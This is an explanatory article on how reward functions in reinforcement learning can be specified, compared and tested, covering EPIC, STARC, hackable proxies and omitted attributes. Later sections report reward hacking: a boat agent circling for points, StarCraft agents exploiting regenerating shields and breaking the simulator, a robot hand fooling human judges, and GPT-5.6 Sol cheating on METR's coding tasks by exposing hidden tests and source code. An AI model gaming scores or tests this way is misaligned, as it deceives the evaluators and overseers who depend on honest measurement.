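# Can an AI agent's fixed reward function be examined and tested?

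## What is a reward function, and what does it mean to fix one?

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each step an agent takes in an environment. It is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. Over many attempts, the program's behaviour shifts towards actions that brought higher totals of these numbers. The agent may be a program that plays a video game, a robot arm, or a language model that answers questions. In every case somebody has to supply the numbers, and most of the theory begins after that.

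Economists and decision theorists use an older, related concept, the utility function, which gives higher scores to preferred outcomes. Writers on AI often use "reward function" and "utility function" interchangeably, but the two functions differ in what they score and in how much can be inferred from their numbers.

### The standard model of an agent

The usual mathematical setting for a reward function is the Markov decision process, which Sutton and Barto (2018) cover in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook. They call the learner and decision maker the agent, and everything outside it the environment. At each moment the environment is in some state. When the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward.

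Course notes from MIT's *Markov Decision Processes* (2024) write the parts out. Besides a set of states and a set of actions, there is a transition model T(s, a, s′), the probability that the next state is s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. There is a reward function R(s, a), the immediate reward for taking a in s. And there is a discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and action, whatever happened earlier. The agent's rule for choosing actions, given what it observes, is its policy. The sum of its rewards over a run, with later ones discounted, is the return:

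G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose a robot has to carry a mug to a table. Its designers choose a reward of −1 for each step on the way and +10 for the step on which it sets the mug down in the right place. A short route takes three steps, so the rewards are −1, −1 and 10. With γ = 0.9, the return is −1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2. A longer route of five steps has a return of 3.12.

Now suppose the short route ends at a cluttered corner of the table, where the robot drops the mug one time in five, and a drop earns −10 instead of +10. The last reward on that route then averages 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, and the expected return falls to −1.9 + 0.81 × 6 = 2.96. The long route now has a slightly higher expected return. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return, so if these are the only two routes, the optimal policy takes the long one.

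The result depends on numbers the designers picked, even when the room, the robot and the mug stay the same. With γ at 0.8, the short route again scores higher, by 2.04 to 1.14. It also scores higher at the original γ of 0.9 if the penalty for a broken mug is 5 instead of 10.

### Utility and the four axioms

In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about when a utility function can represent an agent's preferences. Their agent chooses between lotteries, meaning gambles with known probabilities, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with only one prize. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, restate the four axioms for agents whose outcomes are histories of observations and actions, and illustrate some of them with an apple, a banana and a piece of chocolate:

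- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Indifference differs from having no ranking at all, and some theories drop this axiom to allow for agents of that kind.
- Transitivity: an agent that ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C. Preferences do not run in circles.
- Continuity: if the agent ranks the apple above the banana and the banana above the chocolate, some gamble between apple and chocolate is exactly as good to it as a certain banana.
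- Independence: an agent that prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to a coin of the same weight that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. The shared prize makes no difference.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks every pair of lotteries as the agent does. We can use the continuity axiom to measure utility. For example, we can assign the chocolate a utility of 0 and the apple a utility of 1. If the agent is indifferent between getting the banana for sure and a gamble with a 70% chance of the apple and a 30% chance of the chocolate, the banana's utility is 0.7.

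The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If we multiply all three utilities by 10 and add 5, the new values of 5, 12 and 15 predict exactly the same choices. Utility is therefore unique only up to a positive scale factor and an added constant, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit readings record the same temperatures. Within the theory, we can say that the gap between chocolate and banana is larger than the gap between banana and apple, because that holds on every permitted scale, but not that an agent values an apple twice as much as a banana, because ratios change with the scale. Since each agent's scale is arbitrary, comparing or adding the utilities of two agents requires a further assumption about how to match their scales. The theorem establishes only that a function fitting the preferences exists, and the agent need not compute or represent it.

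Bowling and colleagues point out that, given a utility for whole histories, one can always define the reward for a step as the change in utility it brings. But that reward may depend on everything that happened before, and an agent with limited memory might be unable to compute it. To get a reward that depends only on the latest step, they add a fifth axiom, which governs how much adding the same first step to two different continuations changes the strength of the preference between them. Under all five axioms, the utility of a history equals the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest. This is a slightly more general form of the return, in which the discount may vary from step to step.

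Adding a constant to the reward for every step can change which behavior is optimal, whereas adding a constant to a utility function is harmless. Bowling and colleagues prove that the reward function in their theorem is unique only up to a positive scale factor. In the version of the mug example where the robot never drops the mug, adding 3 to the reward for every step gives the three-step route a return of 14.33 and the five-step route a return of 15.41. The longer route becomes optimal because it collects the bonus more often.

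### Scores from inconsistent choices

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's agent never picks the option it ranks lower. People do, and so do language models, which may answer the same question differently on two occasions. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952, allows for this. Each option has a score, and the chance of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores, a and b:

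P(A over B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives an example with three options whose scores are 0, log 2 and log 9. The exponentials of these scores are 1, 2 and 9. The top option beats the bottom one with probability 9/(9 + 1), or 90%, and the middle one with probability 9/(9 + 2), or about 82%. The middle option beats the bottom one two times in three. In practice, researchers work backwards by recording many choices and looking for the scores that make those choices most probable.

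Many of them then convert the scores to the Elo scale that chess players use, multiplying by 400/ln 10, or about 174. The three options above would score 0, 120 and 382 Elo. A gap of 600 points corresponds to a 97% chance of choosing the higher option. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 language models choose between pairs of tasks and then start on the one they chose, and reported the results in Elo.

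Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the model's predictions, but multiplying the scores does. Doubling them in the example raises the 90% to almost 99%. A large gap between two scores therefore means that an agent reliably picks one option over the other, which it could do even if the two hardly differ in value to it. The model also cannot represent cyclic preferences. If an agent chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each with a probability of 90%, and each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting scores are all equal, just as they are for an agent that tosses a coin. Wang and colleagues therefore measure coherence separately, as the probability that three options drawn at random form a cycle.

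Researchers also use the same formula to build reward functions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents it as the standard basis for a reward model, a network that scores a language model's answers after training on human comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed an influential early version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of an agent's behaviour, asked which was better, and fitted a reward function, using the total reward over each clip as its score in the formula. They also assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, because people make some mistakes even when the choice is obvious. This caps the predicted chance of choosing the better clip at 95%.

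Christiano and colleagues note that their data do not determine the absolute level of the rewards, so they shift the rewards to an average of zero. When the clips are equally long, a constant added to the reward at every step cancels out of the comparison. But in a task like the mug run, where routes differ in length, that constant can decide which route is best.

### Three things called the agent's reward

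In a sentence such as "the robot maximises its reward", the word "reward" can mean three things. The specified reward is the function that designers write, or fit to human judgements, and use to train the agent. The intended objective is what the designers want the agent to achieve, and the specified reward stands in for it. The attributed objective is what an observer infers that the trained agent is pursuing.

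Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, draw nearly the same distinctions, also using a robot and a mug. Their ideal specification is what the designer wants, which is for the robot to move the mug to its new place in reasonable time without breaking the mug or anything else. Their design specification is the formula that goes into the system, which might encourage the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalise it for being slow or misplacing the mug. This formula is usually simpler than what the designer wants. For example, it might omit a penalty for spilling the coffee because nobody thought of that.

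*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) builds this gap into a set of small test environments. Each environment has a reward function that the agent observes and a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measures the behaviour the designers want. The paper classes a problem as one of specification if the two functions differ, and as one of robustness if they agree but the agent still does badly, for instance because conditions have changed since training. This method works because the researchers can write down the intended objective themselves, which often nobody has managed to do outside a toy environment.

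Rudner and Toner's last term, the revealed specification, means the behaviour people observe once the system is in use. The attributed objective is an explanation of that behaviour, and more than one explanation may fit. If every training run ended at a table with a blue cloth, the robot's behaviour would fit both "bring the mug to the table" and "bring the mug to the blue cloth" equally well. Someone would have to move the cloth to find out which objective the robot was following. The training formula does not settle the matter either. Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that trained agents generally do not aim at reward.

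The distinction also applies to uses of the Bradley–Terry model. Christiano and colleagues fitted scores to human choices, then trained an agent using those scores as the specified reward. Wang and colleagues fitted scores to the choices of models that other people had already trained. Their scores summarise the models' behaviour. An observer might use them to attribute objectives to the models, but they need not resemble any function used in training.

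### Two senses of "fixed"

A "fixed" reward function may be one that is constant, so that the same state and action always bring the same reward. It may also be one that the modeller takes as given, as part of the problem statement, so that the modeller's task is to find good behaviour under it. People who object to "fixed reward functions" may have either meaning in mind, and answering one objection does not necessarily answer the other.

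A reward function can be constant and still be open to inquiry. Engineers can keep the mug robot's formula unchanged for years and still ask at any point whether 10 is a sensible penalty for a broken mug. A reward function can also change without being open to inquiry. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard model to cases where a person's preferences change, partly because of what an AI system does. The extended model has a family of reward functions, one for each state of the person's mind, and a rule for how the person moves between those states. Reward is no longer constant, but the modeller still supplies the family and the rule at the outset, as part of the problem's definition.

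In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto explicitly take the reward function as given. They always place the computation of reward outside the agent, because it defines the agent's task and so must be beyond the agent's power to change at will. The agent may know how its rewards arise and still struggle with the task, just as a person may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and be unable to solve it. This choice of where to draw the model's boundary is reasonable, since an agent that could rewrite its reward at will could make any behaviour count as success.

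The main benefit of fixing the function in both senses is that optimal behaviour becomes well defined. One function, together with a discount and a starting state, assigns every policy a single expected return, so any two policies can be ranked. Researchers can then ask whether a learning method approaches the best policy and how much experience it needs, and groups that test different methods on the same task can compare results. Carroll and colleagues model a person whose preferences change, and show that there may then be no policy that is optimal under both the earlier and the later preferences. Someone has to decide which preferences should count, and Carroll and colleagues argue that the mathematical structure alone may not settle that choice.

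This model is convenient, but it leaves several questions unanswered. The mug calculation treats one broken mug as exactly as bad as ten extra steps, ignoring discounting, but doesn't show who chose that ratio or whether a single scale can measure both. It also leaves out whether the people who wanted the mug moved will want the same next year. It identifies the best policy for the formula, but that isn't evidence that a robot trained on the formula has learned that policy or pursues the same thing in another room. Relying on the calculation also means assuming that the formula rewards what the designers meant, although they could have checked the formula for errors before the robot moved.

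## How can a reward function be checked before an agent is trained on it?

The mug robot's designers can check their formula by hand because the robot has only two routes. Most agents have too many possible behaviours to list, so researchers have looked for properties of the reward function itself that they can prove or test before training an agent on it.

### Three ways to specify a reward

When designers write a reward by hand, as in the mug example, another person can read the formula term by term. When a computer can verify the result, designers can use automatic tests instead. For example, a language model learning to program might get a reward of 1 if its code passes every test and 0 otherwise. People can read these tests too, but a finite set of tests covers only some of the inputs the code will receive, and a program that merely stores the expected answers will pass them all.

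Helpfulness and similar qualities are hard to put into a formula or a test, so developers usually fit a reward model to human comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry formula. This model is a neural network with too many parameters for anyone to read. Its developers can hold back some of the comparisons and check how often the model agrees with people on them. But a good result applies only to behaviour like that in the held-back data, as Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC*. Training pushes an agent towards behaviour that scores unusually well, which may be unlike anything the people compared.

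Another common check is to train an agent on the reward and watch what it does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) lists several problems with this. Training takes a lot of computing, and if the agent does badly, the fault may lie in the training method rather than the reward. A good result can also mislead. Suppose a user prefers place A to place B and B to C, while the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent correctly goes to A. But if somebody later blocks the way to A, it goes to C, the place the user likes least. Gleave and colleagues therefore wanted to compare the reward functions directly.

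### Differences that don't matter

Two reward functions can contain entirely different numbers and still rank every policy the same way. Doubling every reward, for instance, doubles every return and leaves the ranking as it was. A less obvious case is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential. To the reward for each step, the designer adds the discounted potential of the next state and subtracts the potential of the present one:

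R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added terms contribute this much to the return:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels against the third, and so on. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. If the run never ends, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the run does end, the designer can make this term zero by giving the final state a potential of zero. In both cases, every return shifts by −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did.

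In the mug example without breakages, the short route has rewards of −1, −1 and 10 and a return of 6.2, and the long route has a return of 3.12. Let the potential of each position be minus its distance from the table in metres. The robot starts 4 metres away, and the short route passes points 3 metres and 1 metre away. With γ at 0.9, the shaped rewards are 0.3, 1.1 and 11, and the return is 0.3 + 0.99 + 8.91 = 10.2, exactly 4 more than before. The long route also gains 4, whichever points it passes through, so its return becomes 7.12. The short route still has the higher return, and the robot now gets a positive reward from its first step instead of only on its last, which can make learning much faster.

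Adding 3 to every reward, by contrast, made the long route optimal, because the mug task ends when the robot reaches the table and a longer route collects the bonus more times. In a task that never ended, a constant bonus would add the same amount to every return, and Gleave and colleagues show that it is then a form of potential shaping.

Designers can also make the mistake of adding a progress bonus that looks like potential shaping but isn't. If the robot earns a point for each step towards the table and loses nothing for stepping back, it can earn points indefinitely by moving back and forth. Gleave and colleagues note that any added term other than potential shaping will change the optimal policies for some reward function in some environment.

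Replacing the rewards for an action's possible outcomes with their probability-weighted average is also harmless, but only while those probabilities stay the same. At the cluttered corner of the table, the robot earned 10 for setting the mug down and −10 for dropping it, which happened one time in five. A function that assigned 6 in both cases would give every policy the same expected return as the original function. If somebody clears the corner and the robot stops dropping mugs, the original function gives 10 each time, while the other still gives 6. Skalse and Alessandro Abate proved in 2023 that, in a given environment, two functions rank all policies identically if and only if some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and this kind of averaging turns one into the other.

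### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

The distance measure that Gleave and colleagues propose, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first removes any potential shaping and then compares what is left. To remove the shaping, it replaces the reward for each step with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random from a distribution the tester chooses, and E takes the average over the draws. The formula adds the discounted average reward for leaving the next state, subtracts the average reward for leaving the present one, and subtracts a constant. If R is shaped with a potential Φ, the terms in Φ(s) and Φ(s′) cancel, and so do the averages of Φ, so the shaped and unshaped versions of a reward give the same C.

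The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two converted functions over a sample of possible steps and turns it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). Positive scaling doesn't change the correlation, so two rewards that differ only in scale and shaping are at distance 0. A reward and its exact opposite are at distance 1.

Gleave and colleagues illustrate the EPIC distance between reward functions on a three-by-three grid. Two of their reward functions look different, since one gives a reward only at the goal and the other at nearly every step, but the distance between them is 0. Two others are 0.27 apart even though they lead to the same best route. The second of these puts a heavy penalty next to that route. If the agent always moves where it intends, it never incurs the penalty, and someone who watched a trained agent would conclude that the two reward functions are equivalent. If the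 floor is slippery, the best policy under the second reward function takes a detour. EPIC detects this difference without anyone having to test an agent on a slippery floor.

The distance also limits how much return a policy can lose when it is optimal under one reward but scored by the other. This loss, called regret, is measured against the best policy for the reward used for scoring. Gleave and colleagues prove that regret is at most 16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ), where D is the distance, ‖R‖ measures the typical size of the rewards, and K is large if the tester's sample seldom includes steps that the optimal policies often take. This bound is loose, since with γ at 0.99 it is already 1,600K‖R‖D.

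*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC's conversion queries a learned reward on steps unlike any in its training data, where the reward's values are inaccurate. EPIC draws the two states of a step independently, so many of these steps are physically impossible, such as jumping across a room.

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), a set of measures from Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, compares two reward functions using the environment's actual transitions. For each reward function, one version calculates the average return V(s) from each state under a reference policy, such as acting at random, and uses V as the shaping potential. It then averages the shaped reward over the next states that can actually follow and divides the result by its overall size to remove the scale. The distance between the two results is zero exactly when the two reward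 functions rank all policies the same way.

STARC also guarantees that if the distance between two rewards is small, switching to a policy that scores at least as well on one can lower the score on the other by only a small share of its possible range. If the distance is large, some such switch lowers it by a large share. This second guarantee is impossible for EPIC, because its distance has to hold for every environment, including those where the next state is random whatever the agent does. All policies earn the same there, so switching policies never lowers the score, however much the rewards differ. STARC avoids this problem by fixing the environment first, but its distance may no longer apply if the environment changes.

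Skalse and colleagues compared the measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments small enough to solve exactly, each with 32 states and 4 actions. EPIC's distance had a correlation of 0.778 with regret, compared with 0.856 for the STARC version that used the same formulas for size and distance. In a simulated robot arm with continuous movements, they had to estimate the distance from samples, and the estimates were poor. They got 0.90 instead of 0 for a potential-shaped copy of the true reward, and 1.71 instead of 2 for the negative of the true reward. The estimates still put the five rewards they tested in the right order, but a designer who saw only the 0.90 could not have known that the two functions were equivalent.

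All these measures need something to compare the proxy with. Researchers who build a benchmark have the true reward because they wrote it. Outside benchmarks, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing reward models built by different methods or from different data, and trusting the largest group that agree. This would catch mistakes peculiar to one model but miss any the human judges made, since every model fitted to their judgements would share them.

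### Hackable pairs

A distance compresses the whole comparison into one number. Designers often have a narrower worry, which is that an agent will raise its score on the proxy while making the real result worse. Skalse's other paper on the subject, written with a different group, turns this into a definition. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

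J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J is a policy's expected return. In other words, some change of policy raises one return and lowers the other. If there is no such change, the pair is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values all three equally, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1]. If the designer leaves out the kitchen, the proxy [1, 1, 0] is still safe. A plan that scores higher on this proxy than another plan cleans at least one more of the attic and bedroom. The other plan can make up at most one room by cleaning the kitchen, so it never earns a higher true reward. If the designer also leaves out the bedroom, the proxy [1, 0, 0] is hackable, because cleaning only the attic earns 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns 0, though the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one.

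Proxies that ignore fine differences are unpredictable in the same way. If the true values of the attic, bedroom and kitchen are [1, 1.5, 2], the proxy [1, 1, 1] is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is unsafe because it ranks the attic and bedroom together (true value 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

So far the robot has either cleaned a room or left it. If it can also choose at random whether to clean, even [1, 1, 0] is no longer safe, because this proxy can rank a worse robot above a better one. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else has an expected return of 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen gets 0 on the proxy but 1 on the true reward.

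Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose their actions at random, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if the two rank every policy identically or at least one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because a policy's expected return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward for taking that action in that state times how often the policy does so, with later occasions discounted. A reward function therefore amounts to a direction in the space of these frequencies. If two reward functions point in different directions, some small change in the frequencies raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. Policies without randomness are isolated points in this space, so a small change from one may not lead to another policy. Random policies fill the gaps between them, which makes such changes possible.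 The theorem still holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal, or only those that are nearly free of randomness.

Taken literally, the theorem implies that almost every proxy anyone has used is hackable, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. A proxy is hackable if it misranks a single pair of policies, even if the difference is tiny or training would never reach either policy. The definition also counts cases that would worry nobody. For example, a proxy for dishwashing might count as hackable because some other policy would have the robot solve climate change but score low on dishwashing. A proof that a proxy is hackable is therefore little help in predicting how much harm will follow. That depends on which policy training produces and what the agent sacrifices along the way.

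### Proxies that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study the case where the agent gives up something the proxy leaves out. In their model, the designer cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each, but resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute requires less of another. The proxy includes only some of the attributes.

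One example is a system that recommends content online. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and adds the four together. Because resources are limited, the squares of the four values cannot sum to more than 100. The proxy covers only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

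Suppose the four values start at 2, 2, 6 and 6, and none can fall below zero. The true total is 16 and the proxy score is 4. At first the system can raise revenue and engagement with spare resources. It then takes resources from diversity and well-being, which still raises the true total while those two are plentiful. When all four values reach 5, the true total is at its maximum of 20, but the proxy score is 10 and can still rise. If the system continues, revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each, the other two fall to zero, and the true total drops to 14.1. Someone who checked halfway through would have seen both scores rising.

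Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that whenever such a process settles down, the omitted attributes end at their lowest possible values. If one were any higher, the agent could trade some of it for more of an attribute in the proxy. Their main theorem assumes that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. Under these conditions, optimising the proxy indefinitely eventually pushes the designer's utility below any given level.

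The cleaning robot avoided this when its proxy omitted the kitchen, because cleaning the attic used up nothing it needed to clean the kitchen. If its battery lasted for only two rooms, the robot would never clean the kitchen under the proxy [1, 1, 0], though it would still clean as many rooms as it could. The harm would be greater if the owner cared much more about the kitchen than the proxy's weights implied. For each omitted item, a designer can therefore ask whether the agent could gain reward by using it up, and how bad that would be.

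The theorem assumes that optimisation never stops and that the proxy never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest requiring the agent to leave every omitted attribute at its starting value, so that any gain on the proxy is also a real gain. They acknowledge that this is hard when nobody has a full list of what the proxy omits. They also suggest replacing the proxy at regular intervals, but then the objective is no longer fixed.

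### Looking for errors by experiment

When nobody can write down the true reward for every case, testers can still look for particular cases that the proxy gets wrong. Gleave and colleagues found that the difficulty depends on where testers look. In their simulated maze, an agent has to get round a wall to reach a goal. They trained four reward functions on data generated from the true reward and added a fifth, called Mirage, designed to make their own method fail. Mirage is identical to the true reward except near a distant spot on the opposite side of the wall from the agent, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. They measured each function's EPIC distance from the true reward, both on steps from an agent that moved at random and on steps from a mixture of random and expert movement. They also trained new agents on each function. Returns closer to zero are better.

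| Reward function | Distance, random movement | Distance, mixture | True return of new agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Fitted to demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Fitted to demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

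Among the four learned rewards, those with a small distance from the true reward also produced good returns. On samples of random movement, Mirage had a smaller distance than any of them, because a randomly moving agent hardly ever reached the flawed spot. On expert movement alone, its distance was 0.00005, about the same as for the true reward compared with itself. The flaw showed up only on the mixture of expert and random movement, in which the agent got round the wall and then wandered. Agents trained on Mirage did about as badly as those trained on the worst learned reward.

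The same problem arose by accident in the two rewards fitted to demonstrations. The fitting method trains an agent alongside the reward, and those agents did well, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1. New agents trained from scratch on the finished rewards reached other parts of the maze, where the rewards were wrong.

Testers can search a language reward model in a similar way. They can generate many answers, sort them by score, and ask people to read the ones at the top, or let a program edit an answer repeatedly and keep each edit that raises the score. One bad answer with a high score proves that the reward model has a flaw, but finding none is much weaker evidence that it has no flaws. Gleave and colleagues point out that any method that treats a reward model as a black box can predict only what happens on the kinds of steps it has tried.

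A tester can also stress-test the evaluator by changing an existing input in a way whose proper effect on the score is known. Padding an answer with empty sentences shouldn't raise its score, and reversing its conclusion should lower it. If the evaluator is a set of automatic tests, the tester can submit a program known to be wrong and see whether it fails. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells a case from Christiano and colleagues in which the evaluators were people, who watched a simulated robot hand on a screen and judged whether it had grasped an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers solved this by adding visual cues that helped the judges estimate depth. Showing the same scene from a second angle before training would have revealed that the judgement depended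 on the camera angle.

These tests take few resources to run, and a failure is easy to interpret, but the tester has to think of the right change. There is also little good evidence on how many flaws such checks catch. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, report one of the larger attempts to measure detection, though their detectors work during training. They collected 15,247 episodes from 15 environments and five training methods, and built six automatic detectors. One flags episodes where the proxy and the true objective diverge, and another looks for impossible scores. Three experts labelled 2,156 of the episodes. The experts judged 78.4% of the flagged episodes to be reward hacking, and the detectors found 81.7% of the hacking the experts had identified.

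I would not assume those figures hold for a new task. The researchers chose the detectors' thresholds on the same labelled episodes, though they used cross-validation to limit the effect. Three of the environments were built to elicit reward hacking. At least two of the detectors require the true reward, which a designer with only a proxy does not have. The paper is also inconsistent about the 2,156 episodes, describing them in one place as the whole labelled set and in another as the episodes without hacking.

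### Reward hacking in practice

*AI Finds A Way* collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, including 16 new ones told by the researchers involved. Dharna and colleagues define reward hacking as an effective but unintended way of obtaining reward, and divide it into two overlapping kinds. In the first, the scoring rule is at fault, while in the second, the agent finds a bug or gap in its environment and the rule itself may be reasonable.

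A well-known case of a faulty reward function comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where players get points for hitting targets along the course. Researchers trained an agent on the game's score, assuming that a high score would mean a good race. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but it scored on average 20% more than human players.

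The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a test of teamwork based on the video game StarCraft II, rewarded agents for damaging enemy units. Some enemies have shields that grow back, so the agents learned to leave them alive, wait for the shields to recover and attack again. When the designers closed this loophole, the agents found ways to break the simulator.

The designers could have used the theory of potential shaping to predict the problem with the shields. They rewarded damage to encourage the agents on the way to victory, but the agents gained reward when an enemy's shield went down and lost none when it recovered. If the designers had derived the reward from a proper potential based on the enemies' remaining strength, the cycle would have brought the agents no net gain. This check requires only the reward formula and the rule that shields recover. The problem with the broken simulator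 is harder to predict because it depends on bugs that nobody knew about.

Dharna and colleagues chose their cases because they were surprising, so we cannot use the collection to estimate how often reward hacking occurs. An evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026 by METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, gives some indication of how much it can matter for one recent language model. METR tested a finished model and the scores were not used for training, but the scoring had the same weakness as a reward based on automatic tests.

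METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

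METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, but with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because this removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. The model's behaviour was the same in each case, so the estimates differ by a factor of more than 20 because of a decision about what the score should reward. METR does not regard any of them as a robust measurement.

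OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication, though METR states that it did not change its conclusions as a result. METR thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate it found may not hold with other instructions. It also warns that a later model with a lower rate might have learned to avoid detection, and that testers without deep access to the developer's systems could not tell this apart from a real drop in cheating.

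## Can a single number express several objectives?

The checks in the previous section compare one reward function with another. They assume that some function scores everything the designers want, even if nobody has written it down. The designer of the content recommender, for example, added four aims together. Researchers disagree about whether a single reward can always express several aims.

### The reward hypothesis

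Taha, in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, traces the debate to 2004, when Richard Sutton proposed that all goals and purposes can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected sum of a single number the agent receives. Sutton seems to hold this view without exceptions. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, recall that after a talk they gave in 2015, he said "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". (A scalar is a single number, and AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with a broad range of abilities.)

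Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton made the stronger claim in *Reward is Enough* (2021) that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". One of their examples is an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn to recognise pebbles, understand tides, drive vehicles, persuade people to help and set up a company.

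Sutton's hypothesis is about which goals a reward can express, while *Reward is Enough* is about which abilities an agent develops by maximising reward. An objection to one claim may therefore not apply to the other. For example, the pebble collector could become very capable even if no reward function captured what its designers wanted.

In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) rejects the stronger claim altogether, arguing that maximising reward fails to explain abilities such as perception, language and imitation. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that maximising reward could produce some abilities, such as imitation, but object to using a single number. Part of their case is biological. An animal values food more when hungry and water more when thirsty, so its brain doesn't weigh the two in a fixed ratio. This is weak evidence against scalar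 rewards, because a reward function can depend on the state, and the state can include how hungry the animal is. Their mathematical objections are harder to answer.

### The axiom that makes reward Markov

Bowling and colleagues set out to find exactly when Sutton's hypothesis holds. The fifth axiom that they add to von Neumann and Morgenstern's four is what makes a reward Markov, meaning that it depends only on the latest step. They call this axiom temporal γ-indifference. Suppose A and B are two possible futures, and t·A means that step t happens first and A follows. Written in terms of utility, the axiom requires

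u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. Putting the same step in front of both futures may shrink the gap between them, but it cannot reverse the preference. Bowling and colleagues state the axiom using only preferences between gambles. If γ(t) is 1, for example, the agent must be indifferent between a coin toss for "t then A" or "B" and a coin toss for "t then B" or "A".

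Without the fifth axiom, a history's utility cannot always be divided into rewards for separate steps. The claim about Markov rewards therefore depends mostly on this axiom, and some simple goals violate it. Suppose a robot passes two junctions and should turn the same way at both. Its first turn determines which turn is better at the second junction, but the axiom does not allow an earlier step to reverse a preference between later ones.

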